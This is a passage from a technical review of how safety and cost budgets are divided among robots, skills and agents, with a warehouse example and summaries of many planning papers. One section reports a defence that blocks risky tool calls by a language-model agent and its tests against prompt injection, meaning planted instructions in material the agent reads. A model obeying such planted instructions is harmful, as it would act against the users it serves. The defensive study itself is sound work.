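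Dolgov and Durfee, in *Optimal Resource Allocation and Policy Formulation in Loosely-Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2004), choose the allocation and all the policies together in one mixed-integer program, without using the curves. Their main resource is equipment, such as cameras for planetary rovers. A rover needs the camera if its policy ever uses it, even once. The warehouse equivalent would be a permit to enter the loading bay, rather than an allowance of near misses there. Permits make the value jump, and tossing a coin to decide whether to enter doesn't smooth the jump, because a robot that might enter the bay needs the permit anyway.

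Dolgov and Durfee prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their program nevertheless found optimal policies for 15 simulated rovers on a ten-by-ten grid in under 30 seconds. Writing down the joint transition probabilities for the same team would take about $10^{74}$ numbers. Limiting an expected quantity, such as average fuel use or the average number of near misses, adds only one linear constraint to the program.

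Which approach is better depends largely on the shape of the curves. If they are concave, the controller can solve each subordinate's problem separately and divide the budget almost instantly, even when the operator changes the limit. If permits or indivisible equipment make the curves jump, the joint program is safer, but the operator has to solve it again for every new limit.

### Many unlike subordinates under common budgets

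More recently, Goldsztajn and Avrachenkov (2024) showed in *Asymptotically Optimal Policies for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* that simple policies approach the best possible average reward as the number of subordinates $N$ grows. Their result covers identical subordinates in problems with several actions and several budgets. Identical subordinates make the problem much easier, because the controller only needs to know what fraction of them is in each state.

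Zhang, Hong and Wang (2025), in *ID policy (with reassignment) is asymptotically optimal for heterogeneous weakly-coupled MDPs*, removed that assumption and let every subordinate have its own model. At every step, the costs have to satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_{k,i}(s_i,a_i)\le\alpha_k N$$

for each type of cost $k$, where $\alpha_k$ is the budget per subordinate. Their controller first solves a linear program in which the budgets only have to hold on average over time. The solution gives each subordinate an ideal policy. The controller then puts the subordinates in a fixed order that spreads the expensive ones along the list. At each step it goes down the list and lets subordinates take their ideal actions until some budget would run out. The rest take an action that costs nothing.

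Zhang and colleagues prove that the long-run average reward per subordinate falls short of the optimum by at most $C/\sqrt N$, where $C$ doesn't depend on $N$, so quadrupling the number of subordinates halves the bound. The proof requires known models, subordinates that change state independently once their actions are chosen, and a zero-cost action in every state. Rewards and costs must also have a common upper bound. Under its ideal policy, each subordinate must settle into a single long-run pattern without cycling, and all of them must do so at or above a common minimum speed. A robot that can get permanently stuck in either of two loading bays may violate this last condition. The theorem doesn't give a value for $C$, so it offers little assurance when there are only two robots.

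*Model Predictive Control is almost Optimal for Heterogeneous Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (Narasimha and Gast, 2025) obtains a bound of the same order with a different controller, which solves a linear program over the next few steps, carries out only the first step and then solves the program again. The main theorem covers subordinates that are either active or passive, with a cap on how many can be active at once. It requires a condition on how subordinates behave when left passive, rather than on the ideal policies, and Narasimha and Gast say the two conditions are not directly comparable. In their simulations, planning five steps ahead was enough to beat the ordered-list method in every case.

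They also extend the result to general weakly coupled problems, but Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Achieving an O(1/N) Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs* that this guarantee rests on a conjecture about how far ahead the controller must plan. Hong and colleagues improve the bound to order $1/N$, but only for identical subordinates and under two additional technical conditions.

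All these guarantees are for budgets that renew at every step, such as a cap on how many robots may drive fast at once. The proofs make it more plausible that splitting a large problem into small ones loses little, but they don't show this for a safety budget that gets used up.

### What the controller has to know

The methods in this section all depend on a model of each subordinate. Boutilier and Lu estimated their models from 3.6 million customer histories, then evaluated the resulting policies in those same models. Their results therefore show how well the method divides a budget when the models are right, but not when they are wrong. A learned robot usually comes without such a model. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019) offers one way around this by defining policies that take a budget as input and output the next one. A later section discusses learned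 curves.

The subordinates also have to be independent, or the slopes are wrong even if each curve was accurate when measured. Suppose each near miss A is allowed makes people detour into B's aisles, so that B moves half a pallet less. The planner should then stop giving budget to A when A's own slope is still half a pallet per near miss higher than B's.

Finally, the curves have to be accurate, especially their slopes. Suppose the planner measures B's curve in a simulator with unrealistically short loading times and gets $12\sqrt b$ instead of $6\sqrt b$. The robots now look identical, so the planner gives each of them five near misses. It predicts 53.7 pallets but gets 40.25, which loses the entire gain from using the curves. If it overstates B's curve threefold, B gets 6.9 near misses and A gets 3.1, and the total drops to 36.8, well below that of an equal split made without any model.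 Overstating both curves by the same factor would have done no harm, because the slopes would still be equal with eight near misses for A and two for B.

In that example the planner wastes budget, but the average number of near misses stays at ten. A mistake about how many near misses a robot causes is more dangerous. Suppose the planner models B's deliveries correctly, but B's sensors miss half of its near misses. B then appears to deliver $6\sqrt{2b}$ pallets from a recorded budget of $b$, which overstates its curve by about 41%. The planner assigns 6.67 near misses to A and 3.33 to B, but B actually causes 6.67, so the true average is 13.3, a third over the limit. The robots also deliver 46.5 pallets, more than the best split of ten could achieve, so an operator who checks only the deliveries and the recorded near misses would conclude that the planner is doing well.

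## How is a budget divided among skills that run one after another?

The two warehouse robots both work every shift, so both of their shares count in full. A robot that runs its skills one after another may never reach some of them. A share for a skill that rarely runs adds little to the average total, so under an expected-cost limit the controller can count only part of that share.

Suppose one robot spends every shift clearing aisles and then unloads a lorry if one arrives late, which happens on one shift in five. Let $b_1$ be the average number of near misses while it clears aisles, and $b_2$ the average while it unloads, counting only shifts with a lorry. The overall average is $b_1+0.2\,b_2$. In general, if the controller calls skill $i$ with probability $p_i$, an expected-cost limit requires

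$$\sum_i p_i\,b_i\le B.$$

If a skill can run several times, its expected number of calls takes the place of $p_i$.

Let the aisle skill have the value curve $12\sqrt{b_1}$ and the unloading skill, which runs only when there is a lorry, the value curve $6\sqrt{b_2}$. Taking one unit from the aisle skill's share frees five units for unloading, but the robot uses them on only one shift in five, so the two effects cancel. The equal-slope rule therefore still holds, with each slope measured on a shift when the skill runs. With a limit of ten near misses on average, the best shares are 9.52 and 2.38, and the robot delivers an average of 38.9 pallets. A planner that ignored the probability and made the shares add up to ten would choose 8 and 2. The robot would then average 35.6 pallets and only 8.4 near misses.

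With the better pair of shares, the robot averages 11.9 near misses on a shift with a lorry, which is slightly over the budget. But shares of 5 and 25 also satisfy the constraint, and they allow an average of 30 near misses on the one shift in five that has a lorry. The rarer a skill is, the more harm the constraint allows it to do when it runs. The discount also depends on a good estimate of $p_i$. If lorries came on half of all shifts, the robot would average 10.7 near misses per shift with the better pair and 17.5 with shares of 5 and 25. A per-run limit allows no discount, because a shift with a lorry can use both shares in full.

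### Searching over the shares

Hong and Williams (2022), in *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation*, apply this constraint to a robot that has to leave a burning building. The robot should get out as quickly as possible while keeping its expected fire damage within a limit $\Delta$. A high-level plan specifies which door or hallway the robot approaches next and what it does if a door is locked. Each leg, such as the walk to door 1, is a separate low-level planning problem on a grid with its own start, goal and dangerous squares. The weight on each leg's share is the probability that the robot walks that leg, so changing the high-level plan also changes the weights.

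The equal-slope rule doesn't work here. Hong and Williams allow only deterministic policies, which take the same action whenever they reach a given state, because they consider these easier to explain and more reliable in safety-critical uses such as flying aircraft. Without randomisation, the value curves rise in steps, so there may be no split at which the slopes match. The planner works through the legs in order, starting each from the distribution of positions in which the previous one finished.

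It chooses the shares with branch and bound, a search method that rules out whole regions of possibilities without checking every point in them. With two legs, every possible pair of shares is a point in a rectangle, and each further leg adds a dimension. A simple range for one leg's share is from 0 to $\Delta$ divided by the smallest probability of walking that leg. For the unloading skill above, this range is 0 to 50.

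1. For each region, compute a lower bound and an upper bound on the best evacuation time that any shares in the region can achieve.
2. Take the region with the smallest lower bound, split it in two along its longest side and compute bounds for both halves.
3. Stop when the smallest upper bound and the smallest lower bound are close enough together.

The lower bound is optimistic. Suppose a region gives the walk to door 1 a share of between 4 and 6 units of damage. The planner works out how fast the walk could be using up to 6 units, but counts only 4 against the high-level plan's limit. No real plan in the region can beat the resulting time. For the upper bound, the planner takes the low-level policies it has found, counts the average damage they cause, and looks for a high-level plan that stays within the limit. The upper bound is that plan's time, or infinity if the planner finds no such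 plan. The planner keeps the best usable plan so far, so the operator can stop the search early and still have something to execute.

The search converges because there are finitely many deterministic plans, and each corresponds to one point in the space of shares. A small enough region contains at most one of these points, and the difference between the damage charged and the damage caused is too small to make an infeasible plan look feasible. Both bounds then equal the time of the one feasible plan, or are infinite if the region has no feasible plan. This proof assumes that the planner solves every low-level problem exactly when it computes lower bounds. Hong and Williams say this can take too long in practice, so in their tests the planner accepted an approximate solution based on a penalty per unit of damage. The bounds remain valid, but the theorem no longer guarantees that they meet.

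The number of legs is probably the main obstacle to using this method on larger tasks. With 20 legs, halving every side of a single region produces about a million smaller ones.

### The evacuation test

Hong and Williams tested the planner on one six-room building. Each door is locked with probability 0.1, and the robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.85 and slips sideways otherwise. For comparison, they merged the rooms into one flat problem with 18,644 states and solved it as a mixed-integer program, which took 127 to 405 seconds. For all seven damage limits, the hierarchical planner found a plan that met the limit in under 20% of that time. The gap in this table is how much slower the plan was than the best possible one.

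| Damage limit | Best expected evacuation time | Gap at 20% of the baseline's time | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 145.71 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0.1 | 145.64 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 145.11 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 144.70 | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| 5 | 143.48 | 1.19% | 1.19% |
| 8 | 142.68 | 1.74% | 0.45% |
| 10 | 142.18 | 0.04% | 0.04% |

In their discussion, Hong and Williams give 1.19% as the worst gap at the 20% mark, but their results list 1.74% for a damage limit of 8. Even gaps this small matter, because raising the limit a thousandfold, from 0.01 to 10, shortens the best evacuation by only 2.4%. With a gap of 1.74%, the plan for a limit of 8 takes about 145.2 on average, which is slower than the best plan for a limit of 1. The plan for a limit of 5 is also slower than the best plan for a limit of 1. In both cases the planner had quickly found a plan that met the limit, but it had gained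 very little speed from the extra budget.

The limit of 10 applies to expected damage, not to the damage in each evacuation. Each hazardous square does 50 units of damage, so the limit allows the robot to step on one such square in a fifth of all evacuations, or on ten in one evacuation out of fifty. An operator who wants damage to stay below 10 in every evacuation needs a plan that never touches a hazardous square.

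### Dividing an allowed chance of failure

The evacuation planner has an exact model of how each move can go wrong, but for learned skills the designer usually has only test runs. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) divides a limit on the probability of failure among such skills. In its example, a system must cross a labyrinth with probability at least 0.95, and touching lava in any room counts as failure. A separate learned policy handles each room, and the method assigns each policy a minimum probability of success.

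If the route crosses five rooms, the five minimums must multiply to at least 0.95. Equal minimums would be about 0.990, which allows each policy to fail 1.02% of the time. An equal split under the union bound would allow slightly less, 1%, because it ignores the fact that a later policy can fail only if the robot survived the earlier rooms. The discount for skills that may not run therefore applies here too, but it is very small when failures are rare.

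Each policy has to reach its minimum success rate from every position where it is allowed to start, and every position where one policy may finish must be an allowed start for the next. This prevents a skill from leaving the next one in a bad starting position, but it makes the training requirements stricter. If a policy falls short, the method estimates what that policy can achieve and recalculates the other minimums, or plans a route that avoids that policy's room. For example, if one of the five policies reaches only 0.97, the other four need about 0.995. Neary and colleagues prove that the whole task meets its specification if every policy meets its own. In practice, they estimate the policies' success rates from samples, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

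A pass-or-fail criterion treats a drone that clears an obstacle by a metre the same as one that clears it by a centimetre. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) uses a numerical loss instead. It represents each possible chain of agents as a path through a graph whose edges are the agents. The user sets a risk budget $\alpha$, say 0.1, and the algorithm looks for the chain with the lowest value-at-risk, which is the smallest threshold that all of the chain's agents' losses stay under in at least 90% of runs.

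To estimate it, the algorithm divides $\alpha$ among the agents. If the first of two agents gets 0.04 and the second 0.06, the algorithm finds the loss that the first exceeds in 4% of sampled runs and the loss that the second exceeds in 6%, and takes the larger. By the union bound, at least one agent exceeds that value in at most 10% of runs. Trying every division of every chain would take too long, so a dynamic programme builds the chains one agent at a time. For each point in the graph and each amount of $\alpha$ used so far, it keeps only the best partial chain.

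Shabadi and Alur tested this on four simulated control tasks with agents trained by reinforcement learning. In the largest, a point moves through a grid of 16 rooms along one of 16 possible chains of eight agents. With the budget $\alpha=0.1$ divided into 100 equal parts, the agents on the chosen chain got 16, 0, 10, 23, 19, 11, 7 and 14 parts. An equal split would have given each of them 12.5. The agent with a share of zero had no sampled loss above its threshold, but this doesn't prove that its loss can never exceed the threshold. In all four tasks, the algorithm chose the same chain as an exhaustive comparison. The thresholds that should have held 90% of the time held in 89.8% to 91.2% of fresh runs.

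The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results because it includes an allowance for sampling error that grows with the size of the graph. For the 16-room task, with 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the theorem as stated guarantees only that the threshold holds in about 51% of runs. Reducing the allowance to one percentage point would take around 15 million samples. A second theorem shows that, with unlimited samples and independent losses, the union bound wastes at most $\alpha^2/2$, or half a percentage point here. In a separate simulation with correlated losses, the estimates were reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5 but were unreliable when all the losses were identical.

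Shabadi and Alur define a chain's loss as the largest loss of any one agent, which is the most important difference from a safety budget. This makes sense in the drone example, where the closest approach to an obstacle matters and the sum of all approaches means little. But the method doesn't limit the total loss across the chain. If the loss counted near misses, a threshold of three would allow 24 in a chain of eight skills.

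### One limit for two levels

Gorbov and colleagues' two-level method, Imagine to Ensure Safety, applies a single limit to all the stretches between subgoals. It doesn't divide that limit among them, though the setup seems well suited to division.

The high-level policy learns to estimate the cost from the current state to the end of the run. During training, the multiplier on this cost rises while the estimate is above the limit and falls while it is below. The low-level policy has a different safety term, which uses a learned model to predict the next few states. Training picks one of these predicted states at random and, if it looks unsafe, penalises the policy using a weight that the designer fixes in advance. The low-level policy never receives a share of the limit, so it behaves the same way whether the run has used none of the limit or nearly all of it.

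The high level doesn't track accumulated cost either. Its update compares the estimated cost of the rest of the run with the full limit, wherever the robot is. With a limit of 25, a robot that has already accumulated a cost of 20 still has a target of 25 for the rest of the run.

The method performs well on average cost, the usual standard. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate a C-shaped maze, and each step too close to a wall cost one unit. The robot reached the goal in 88% of runs, with an average cost of 15.2 against a limit of 25. The best method without a hierarchy reached it in 38% of runs, with an average cost of 83.6. Several others stayed within the limit but never reached the goal, mainly because the robot stood still, according to Gorbov and colleagues. On a harder, W-shaped maze, their method succeeded in 35% of runs, with an average cost of 183 against a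 limit of 200.

They also write that the method consistently meets the limit across its five training runs, but this seems false for the C-shaped maze. The mean cost there is reported as 15.2 ± 17.3, where 17.3 is presumably the standard deviation. Costs can't be negative, so if all five runs had stayed within the limit of 25, a mean of 15.2 would allow a standard deviation of at most about 13. At least one run must have ended with a cost above the limit.

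Removing either level's safety term worsened the results in the same maze. Without the low-level term, costs varied more, because the robot could pick a safe subgoal and then cut a corner on the way to it. Giving each stretch between subgoals its own share of the budget might address the same problem, but Gorbov and colleagues didn't test this.

### Passing on what is left

A controller can subtract each skill's cost from the budget as it goes and leave the remainder for the next skill, rather than fixing shares in advance. Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2023) do this in *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning* for robots that can't fully observe their surroundings. Whenever a skill finishes, their planner simulates possible sequences of further skills and picks the next one, with the whole remaining budget available. They prove that the expected-cost limit holds,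 even if the planner has to cut its search short, as long as the expected cost of the chosen skill and everything after it always fits within the remainder.

The planner can hold budget back for later skills because the simulations include them. However, the guarantee assumes that each skill stays within whatever budget it is given. Without such skills, the search only steers the robot towards meeting the limit, and the robot may reach a state from which it can't continue safely. The remaining budget is also an estimate, since a robot that can't tell whether it has had a near miss has to subtract the expected number of near misses. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026), which addresses combinatorial problems rather than safety, uses a learned policy to set how much of the remaining budget each subgoal may use.

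In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) carry the remaining budget from step to step of a language-model agent that uses tools such as search, email and file storage. Each workflow starts with a budget of 20, and every tool call uses some of it. A set of rules determines the amount, which a separate language model then adjusts. Before that adjustment, a harmless search uses about 0.4 and sending a message that the rules classify as high-risk uses at least 10.8, so the budget covers only one such message.

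Before each step, the system samples 200 possible outputs for the proposed action and computes how much of the safety budget each would use. It then averages roughly the worst 5%, giving the most weight to the very worst, and compares this estimate with the remaining budget. If the estimate is lower, the step goes ahead. If the two are equal, the step goes ahead and the workflow ends there. If the estimate is higher, the system blocks the action and has the agent propose another. After a few failed attempts, typically three, the system returns a fixed safe response and stops.

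This is stricter than an average, but it isn't a per-run limit, because the agent's final output can be worse than the estimate. The check also covers only the next step and reserves no budget for later ones, so an agent that sends an optional high-risk message early may have too little left for the one message the user asked for.

Pan and colleagues tested the system against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the user's request or in material the agent reads. They averaged the results over four language models.

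| Version of the system | Successful attacks through the request | Successful attacks through other material |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.9% | 48.6% |
| Full system | 45.2% | 29.7% |
| Full system without the budget check | 85.5% | 55.0% |

Replacing the worst-case estimate with an ordinary average raised the first figure from 45.2% to 78.9%, about the same as having no defence. This supports the earlier concern that an average can hide rare but serious harm. The comparison without the budget check removes the limit altogether, so it can't show whether passing on a remainder works better than giving each step a fixed share of the 20.

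The protection makes the agent slower and more restrictive. The system took 2.34 times as long to run as an undefended agent, mostly because of the sampling. In a test with GPT-4o on another benchmark, it missed 3.9% of risky cases and wrongly flagged 36.7% of harmless ones. Pan and colleagues describe both rates as low, and the false-alarm rate was the lowest of the defences they compared. When they corrupted 10% of the risk scores at random, the attack success rate rose by only half a percentage point, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 63.6% to 59.4%. Random errors partly cancel out over 200 samples. A scorer that consistently underestimates one type of action would be more dangerous, because every sample would contain the same error and the remaining budget would look larger than it is.

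## When should budget move between subordinates during a run?

Moving budget during a run helps when the controller learns something it couldn't have known at the start. Suppose the warehouse planner has divided a budget of ten near misses, giving eight to A and two to B. Halfway through the shift, A has caused three and B none. A customer then cancels most of A's remaining orders, while work in B's aisles picks up. The planner now estimates the value curves for the rest of the shift at $4\sqrt b$ for A and $6\sqrt b$ for B. If A keeps its remaining five units and B keeps its two, the robots would deliver another 17.4 pallets. Moving three units from A to B would raise that to 19.1, the most that any whole-number split of the remaining seven allows.

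### Withdraw first, then grant

Let $c_i$ be the cost that subordinate $i$ has caused so far, and let $u_i$ be its outstanding share, the cost it may still cause. The total stays within the limit on every run if each subordinate keeps to its share and, at every moment,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i+\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i\le B.$$

A near miss moves one unit from a robot's outstanding share to its spent cost, which leaves the sum unchanged. Only a grant can raise the sum, so the controller has to check the rule only when it grants budget.

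The planner's transfer satisfies the rule before and after, but the order of the messages matters in between.

| Moment | Already spent | A may still cause | B may still cause | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Only B has its new share | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| Only A has its new share | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Both have their new shares | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

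If the planner tells B about its larger share before it tells A about its smaller one, A can still use up its old share. The shift can then end with eight near misses from A and five from B, which is three over the limit, even though both robots followed the latest instructions they received. The planner therefore has to withdraw budget from one robot before granting it to the other.

The planner must wait for A's reply before granting B more, because A may have more near misses while the withdrawal message is on its way. If A has already reached six, it has only two units left to give up, and the planner can't grant B three. A's reply therefore has to state how much it is releasing. If that reply gets lost, the planner must assume A still has its old share, so a few units go unused and the robots deliver fewer pallets. Losing the message to B has no worse effect. If the connection fails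 completely, the current shares can serve as the back-up split described earlier.

An agent also needs budget to finish a move it has started. If the controller withdraws budget while A is halfway round a blind corner, A has to keep enough to cover whatever it meets there. A later section discusses mechanisms that enforce these counts.

*Agent Contracts* (2026) describes similar accounting for the resources that AI agents consume. The controller holds back a reserve, typically 10–15% of the total, and agents that finish return what they didn't use to a common pool:

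$$B_{\text{available}}=B_{\text{reserve}}+\sum_{j\ \text{finished}}(b_j-c_j).$$

Waiting for an agent to finish avoids the problem in the table, because a finished agent can't spend its old share. But the planner then can't move budget from A while A is still working. The formula also needs to subtract grants already made from the pool. Suppose the reserve is one unit and a finished robot leaves three. The formula gives four units even after the planner has granted all four to B, so a planner that applied it literally could grant the same units again to a third robot.

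### Unspent budget under an average limit

Under an expected-cost limit, a robot that stays below its share on one shift doesn't necessarily free any budget to move, because its good shifts may be making up for its bad ones. Suppose robot A has a share of eight near misses per shift and averages eight, causing four on half of all shifts and twelve on the other half, while robot B always causes two. If the planner gives B the four units that A doesn't use on good shifts, and B uses them, the total is ten on good shifts and fourteen on bad ones. This raises the average from ten to twelve. To keep the average at ten, the planner would have to take as much from B on bad shifts as it adds on good ones, and B has only two units to lose.

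A safer method is to subtract what the subordinates have actually spent from the budget and divide only the remainder. Boutilier and Lu, in *Budget Allocation for Sequential Customer Engagement*, call this dynamic budget reallocation. At every step, their controller observes each customer's state, divides the remaining advertising money with the greedy method described earlier, and carries out only the next action. It can move money away from a customer who has lost interest, which a single allocation at the start can't do. Because early overspending reduces later allocations, this method also lowers the chance of exceeding the budget in a particular run.

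Boutilier and Lu put "guarantees" in quotation marks when they write that reallocation guarantees the budget. A robot can't know in advance how many near misses a corner will cause, so besides reallocating, it would have to stop taking risky corners once the remaining budget couldn't cover the worst outcome. The benefit of reallocation also depends on how much the controller can influence. Reallocation helped very little in the model built from an advertiser's records, where the actions had little effect.

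### Iterative risk allocation

A controller can find budget worth moving by looking for shares that the current plan doesn't fully use. *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems with Constraints on Probability* (Ono and Williams, 2008) applies this idea to a single vehicle with a limit on its probability of failure. The paper gives the example of a racing driver whose probability of crashing must not exceed 0.1%. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so the driver should take most of the allowed risk at the corners.

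The iterative risk allocation algorithm divides the allowed probability of failure among the time steps of the plan. By the union bound, the whole plan meets the limit if each step stays within its share and the shares add up to no more than the limit.

1. Give every time step an equal share.
2. Find the best path that keeps to these shares.
3. Wherever the path doesn't need its whole share, lower that share part of the way towards the risk that the path actually takes.
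4. Divide the freed risk equally among the steps that use their whole share, and return to step 2. Stop when the path no longer improves noticeably.

Suppose the limit is 5% and the plan has five time steps, so each gets 1%. The best path takes only 0.2% risk at four steps and the full 1% at the fifth. If the algorithm removes 70% of the unused risk, the four shares fall to 0.44% and free 2.24 percentage points in total. The fifth share rises to 3.24%, so the next path can pass closer to the wall there.

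The path never gets worse from one round to the next, because the old path still fits the lowered shares and raising the other shares only adds possibilities. The algorithm also lowers shares before raising any, so their sum never exceeds the limit.

This method may stop too early, however. Once every share is fully used, it has nothing left to move, even if the last unit is worth much more to one agent than to another. If A and B each used all of a five-unit share, the method would leave the split at five and five, although eight and two delivers about two more pallets. Ono and Williams acknowledge in *Iterative Risk Allocation* that full use of every share doesn't prove that an allocation is the best.

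Their 2008 motion-planning paper tests the algorithm on a simulated underwater vehicle that maps the seafloor. The vehicle had to stay as low as possible for 100 seconds, with at most a 5% chance of hitting the bottom. The simulation used real depth data from Monterey Bay.

| Method | Chance of hitting the seafloor | Average altitude (lower is better) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoidal relaxation, a very cautious bound | Below 0.001% | 99.3 | 1.9 s |
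| Iterative risk allocation | 3.7% | 55.2 | 4.1 s |
| Particle control, a sampling method | 8.5% | 51.1 | 481.2 s |

Iterative risk allocation nearly halved the altitude by using most of the risk that the cautious method had left unused. The comparison doesn't include equal shares under the union bound, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from moving risk and how much from a less wasteful bound.

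The evidence that iterative risk allocation gets close to the best allocation is stronger. For linear systems with normally distributed disturbances, Ono and Williams prove that the allocation problem is convex if its objective is convex and the overall risk limit is at most 50%. A standard subgradient method with shrinking steps can then approach the optimum, though slowly. On 237 random problems, iterative risk allocation found slightly better solutions on average than 300 rounds of the subgradient method, and took 0.33 seconds instead of 26.4.

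The original algorithm has to start from a plan that respects every share, and no such plan exists if an equal split makes the corner impossible. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) therefore moves unused risk to the constraints that the current path violates, so the planner can use reallocation to find an initial acceptable plan. In *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems*, Ono and Williams (2009) extended risk allocation from the time steps of one vehicle to several vehicles by setting a common price on risk, as described in the section on prices.

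### Moving risk between navigating agents

Parimi and Williams (2025), in *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation*, combine these ideas for a team of learned agents that navigate from camera images. Reinforcement learning gives the agents a policy for short trips and estimates of each trip's length and risk. The planner links these trips into a graph and looks for routes that minimise total length while keeping total risk within a shared budget $\Delta$.

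The planner is based on conflict-based search, which plans each agent's route separately and then checks for collisions. When two agents would collide, it tries two alternatives, each of which bars one of them from that place at that time. The barred agent's detour may be riskier than its original route, so its share of the budget may no longer be enough. The planner therefore stores a set of budget shares with every alternative it considers.

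The paper's approach first gives each of the $N$ agents an equal share of the budget, $\Delta/N$, and looks for each agent's shortest route within that share. If an agent has no such route, budget can be moved using one of two transfer methods, the simpler of which is EQUIRIS.

1. For every agent, find the safest route, however long it is. The risk of that route is the least budget the agent can manage with.
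2. Add up the shortfalls of the agents that failed to find a route, and add up the slack of the others.
3. If the shortfall is larger than the slack, abandon this alternative. Otherwise, give each failing agent exactly its minimum and take the difference from the other agents in a fixed order.

Suppose three agents start with four units each, and their safest routes need seven, one and two. The first agent is three units short, while the second has three units of slack and the third has two. If the second agent comes first in the order, EQUIRIS takes all three units from it, leaving shares of seven, one and four. The second agent now has to take its safest route, which may be a long detour, while the third keeps its slack. Taking units from both might have made the routes shorter overall, but EQUIRIS never checks this. The other transfer method, WALRIS, adjusts a common price on risk until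 the agents' choices fit the budget.

Parimi and Williams tested both methods on 1,500 problems in a simple two-dimensional map and four simulated indoor scenes, with teams of five or ten agents. For each problem, they computed the total risk of the safest plan and of the shortest plan, then set $\Delta$ at five levels between the two. A run counted as a success if it had no collisions and stayed within the risk budget.

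At the tightest level, where the budget equals the risk of the safest plan, EQUIRIS succeeded on 74% of problems in the simple map and 76% in the indoor scenes. WALRIS did better at this level, but with slightly more budget, both succeeded on nearly all problems. WALRIS also found shorter routes than EQUIRIS when the budget was moderate or large. In one illustrated problem, agents using WALRIS took 15 steps on average at the tightest level and 10.5 at the next.

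On hard problems with ten agents, equal shares without reallocation never succeeded at any budget level. When the planner could move budget during the run, three different starting splits all did well, and almost equally so. This suggests that an operator needn't spend much effort on the initial split if the planner can correct it.

Readers should still be cautious about a success rate of exactly zero, because the problems were presumably harder on equal shares than many real tasks would be. At the loosest budget level, the total was large enough for the shortest plan. If the searches had time to finish, every problem must have included at least one agent that couldn't find a route on a tenth of that total. This could happen when one agent's goal lies in a risky area.

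All these transfers also happen during planning, before any agent moves. At that point the planner holds every share, no agent has used any budget, and no agent can act on an old message. To use the method mid-run, the controller would have to replace $\Delta$ with the remaining budget and follow the message order described above. It might also have to wait, since the experiments allowed one minute of planning per agent, or ten minutes for a team of ten. The worst-case computing time grows exponentially with the number of agents, and neither transfer method guarantees that the planner will find a valid plan if one exists.

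The budget covers predicted risk, which the simulator bases on how close the agents come to obstacles, rather than the number or probability of collisions. Parimi and Williams note that systematic errors in the learned estimates distort the effective budget, and that their agents may do worse in unfamiliar buildings. If the planner puts too much risk on one agent, they suggest lowering the whole team's budget. Capping each agent's share would be more direct.

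### Shares for an hour, actions for a second

A controller can also move budget on a schedule. *Hierarchical Decentralized Stochastic Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kaza, Anantharaman and Meshram, 2025) analyses a system with two decision time scales. At the start of each epoch, a global controller observes the whole system and assigns shares that add up to at most $B$, a budget that counts units of action rather than harm. Local controllers then act for $T$ steps, each keeping its total use within its share. One motivating example is forest fires, where a central agency moves resources between regions every few days and local commanders make decisions every few hours.

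In the warehouse, the planner might set shares every hour while the robots choose movements every second. The planner doesn't need to follow each movement, and no share has to change mid-hour. If every share expires at the end of the hour, the planner can collect the counts before it grants new shares, which satisfies the rule about withdrawing first. A robot that misses the new message has to stop taking risks because its old share has expired.

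Kaza and colleagues compare two versions of this system. In the central version, one optimisation chooses all the shares and local policies to maximise long-run reward. In the federal version, each local controller maximises its own reward within the current epoch, and the global controller accounts for this when choosing shares. They prove that both versions have a unique optimal value and that a standard iterative algorithm converges to it. The central version is always at least as good, and they call the difference the cost of autonomy. This difference is no larger than the loss from keeping the central version's shares while letting the local controllers follow their short-term policies.

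A small example, a process with a good state and a bad state, shows where the loss comes from. Acting in the bad state earns 0.5 instead of 0.25, but it cuts the chance of reaching the good state next from 0.8 to 0.2. A local controller that looks only one step ahead always acts, and its long-run value is about 66 to 67. The central solution waits in the bad state and reaches about 75. The example has only one local controller, which always gets the whole budget, so it illustrates short-sightedness but doesn't test how well the system divides a budget. The theory is presented without larger experiments.

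The two versions are equally good when the policy that looks best within an epoch also leaves the system in the best position for the next one. Kaza and colleagues give conditions that ensure this. States must be ranked from worse to better, and rewards must not fall as the state improves or as more action is taken. Better states and the locally best policy must also make good future states more likely. These conditions are plausible for fires, since sending more crews today leaves a smaller fire tomorrow, but less so for a robot that can meet its hourly target by stopping in a crowded corner.

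Their model also assumes that the processes are independent, that the controllers know how the processes behave, and that each action uses a known amount of budget. As with advertising money, the last assumption doesn't carry over to near misses.

### How often to reallocate

Longer epochs can leave budget idle for longer after circumstances change, while shorter ones require more messages and give the planner less evidence for each decision. If A's near misses occur independently at a constant average rate of one an hour, A will have none in a given hour about 37% of the time. A planner that treats one quiet hour as proof of low need will often take budget that A needs an hour later. A change in orders, a breakdown or a finished job is a much better sign of future need than a short run of luck.

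The planner can therefore combine a regular schedule with transfers that respond to such events. One transfer takes three messages: a withdrawal, a reply and a grant, while redividing the whole budget among $n$ robots can require $n$ reports and $n$ new shares. Withdrawn units are unusable until the new grants arrive, so fewer, larger transfers are better when the connection is slow.

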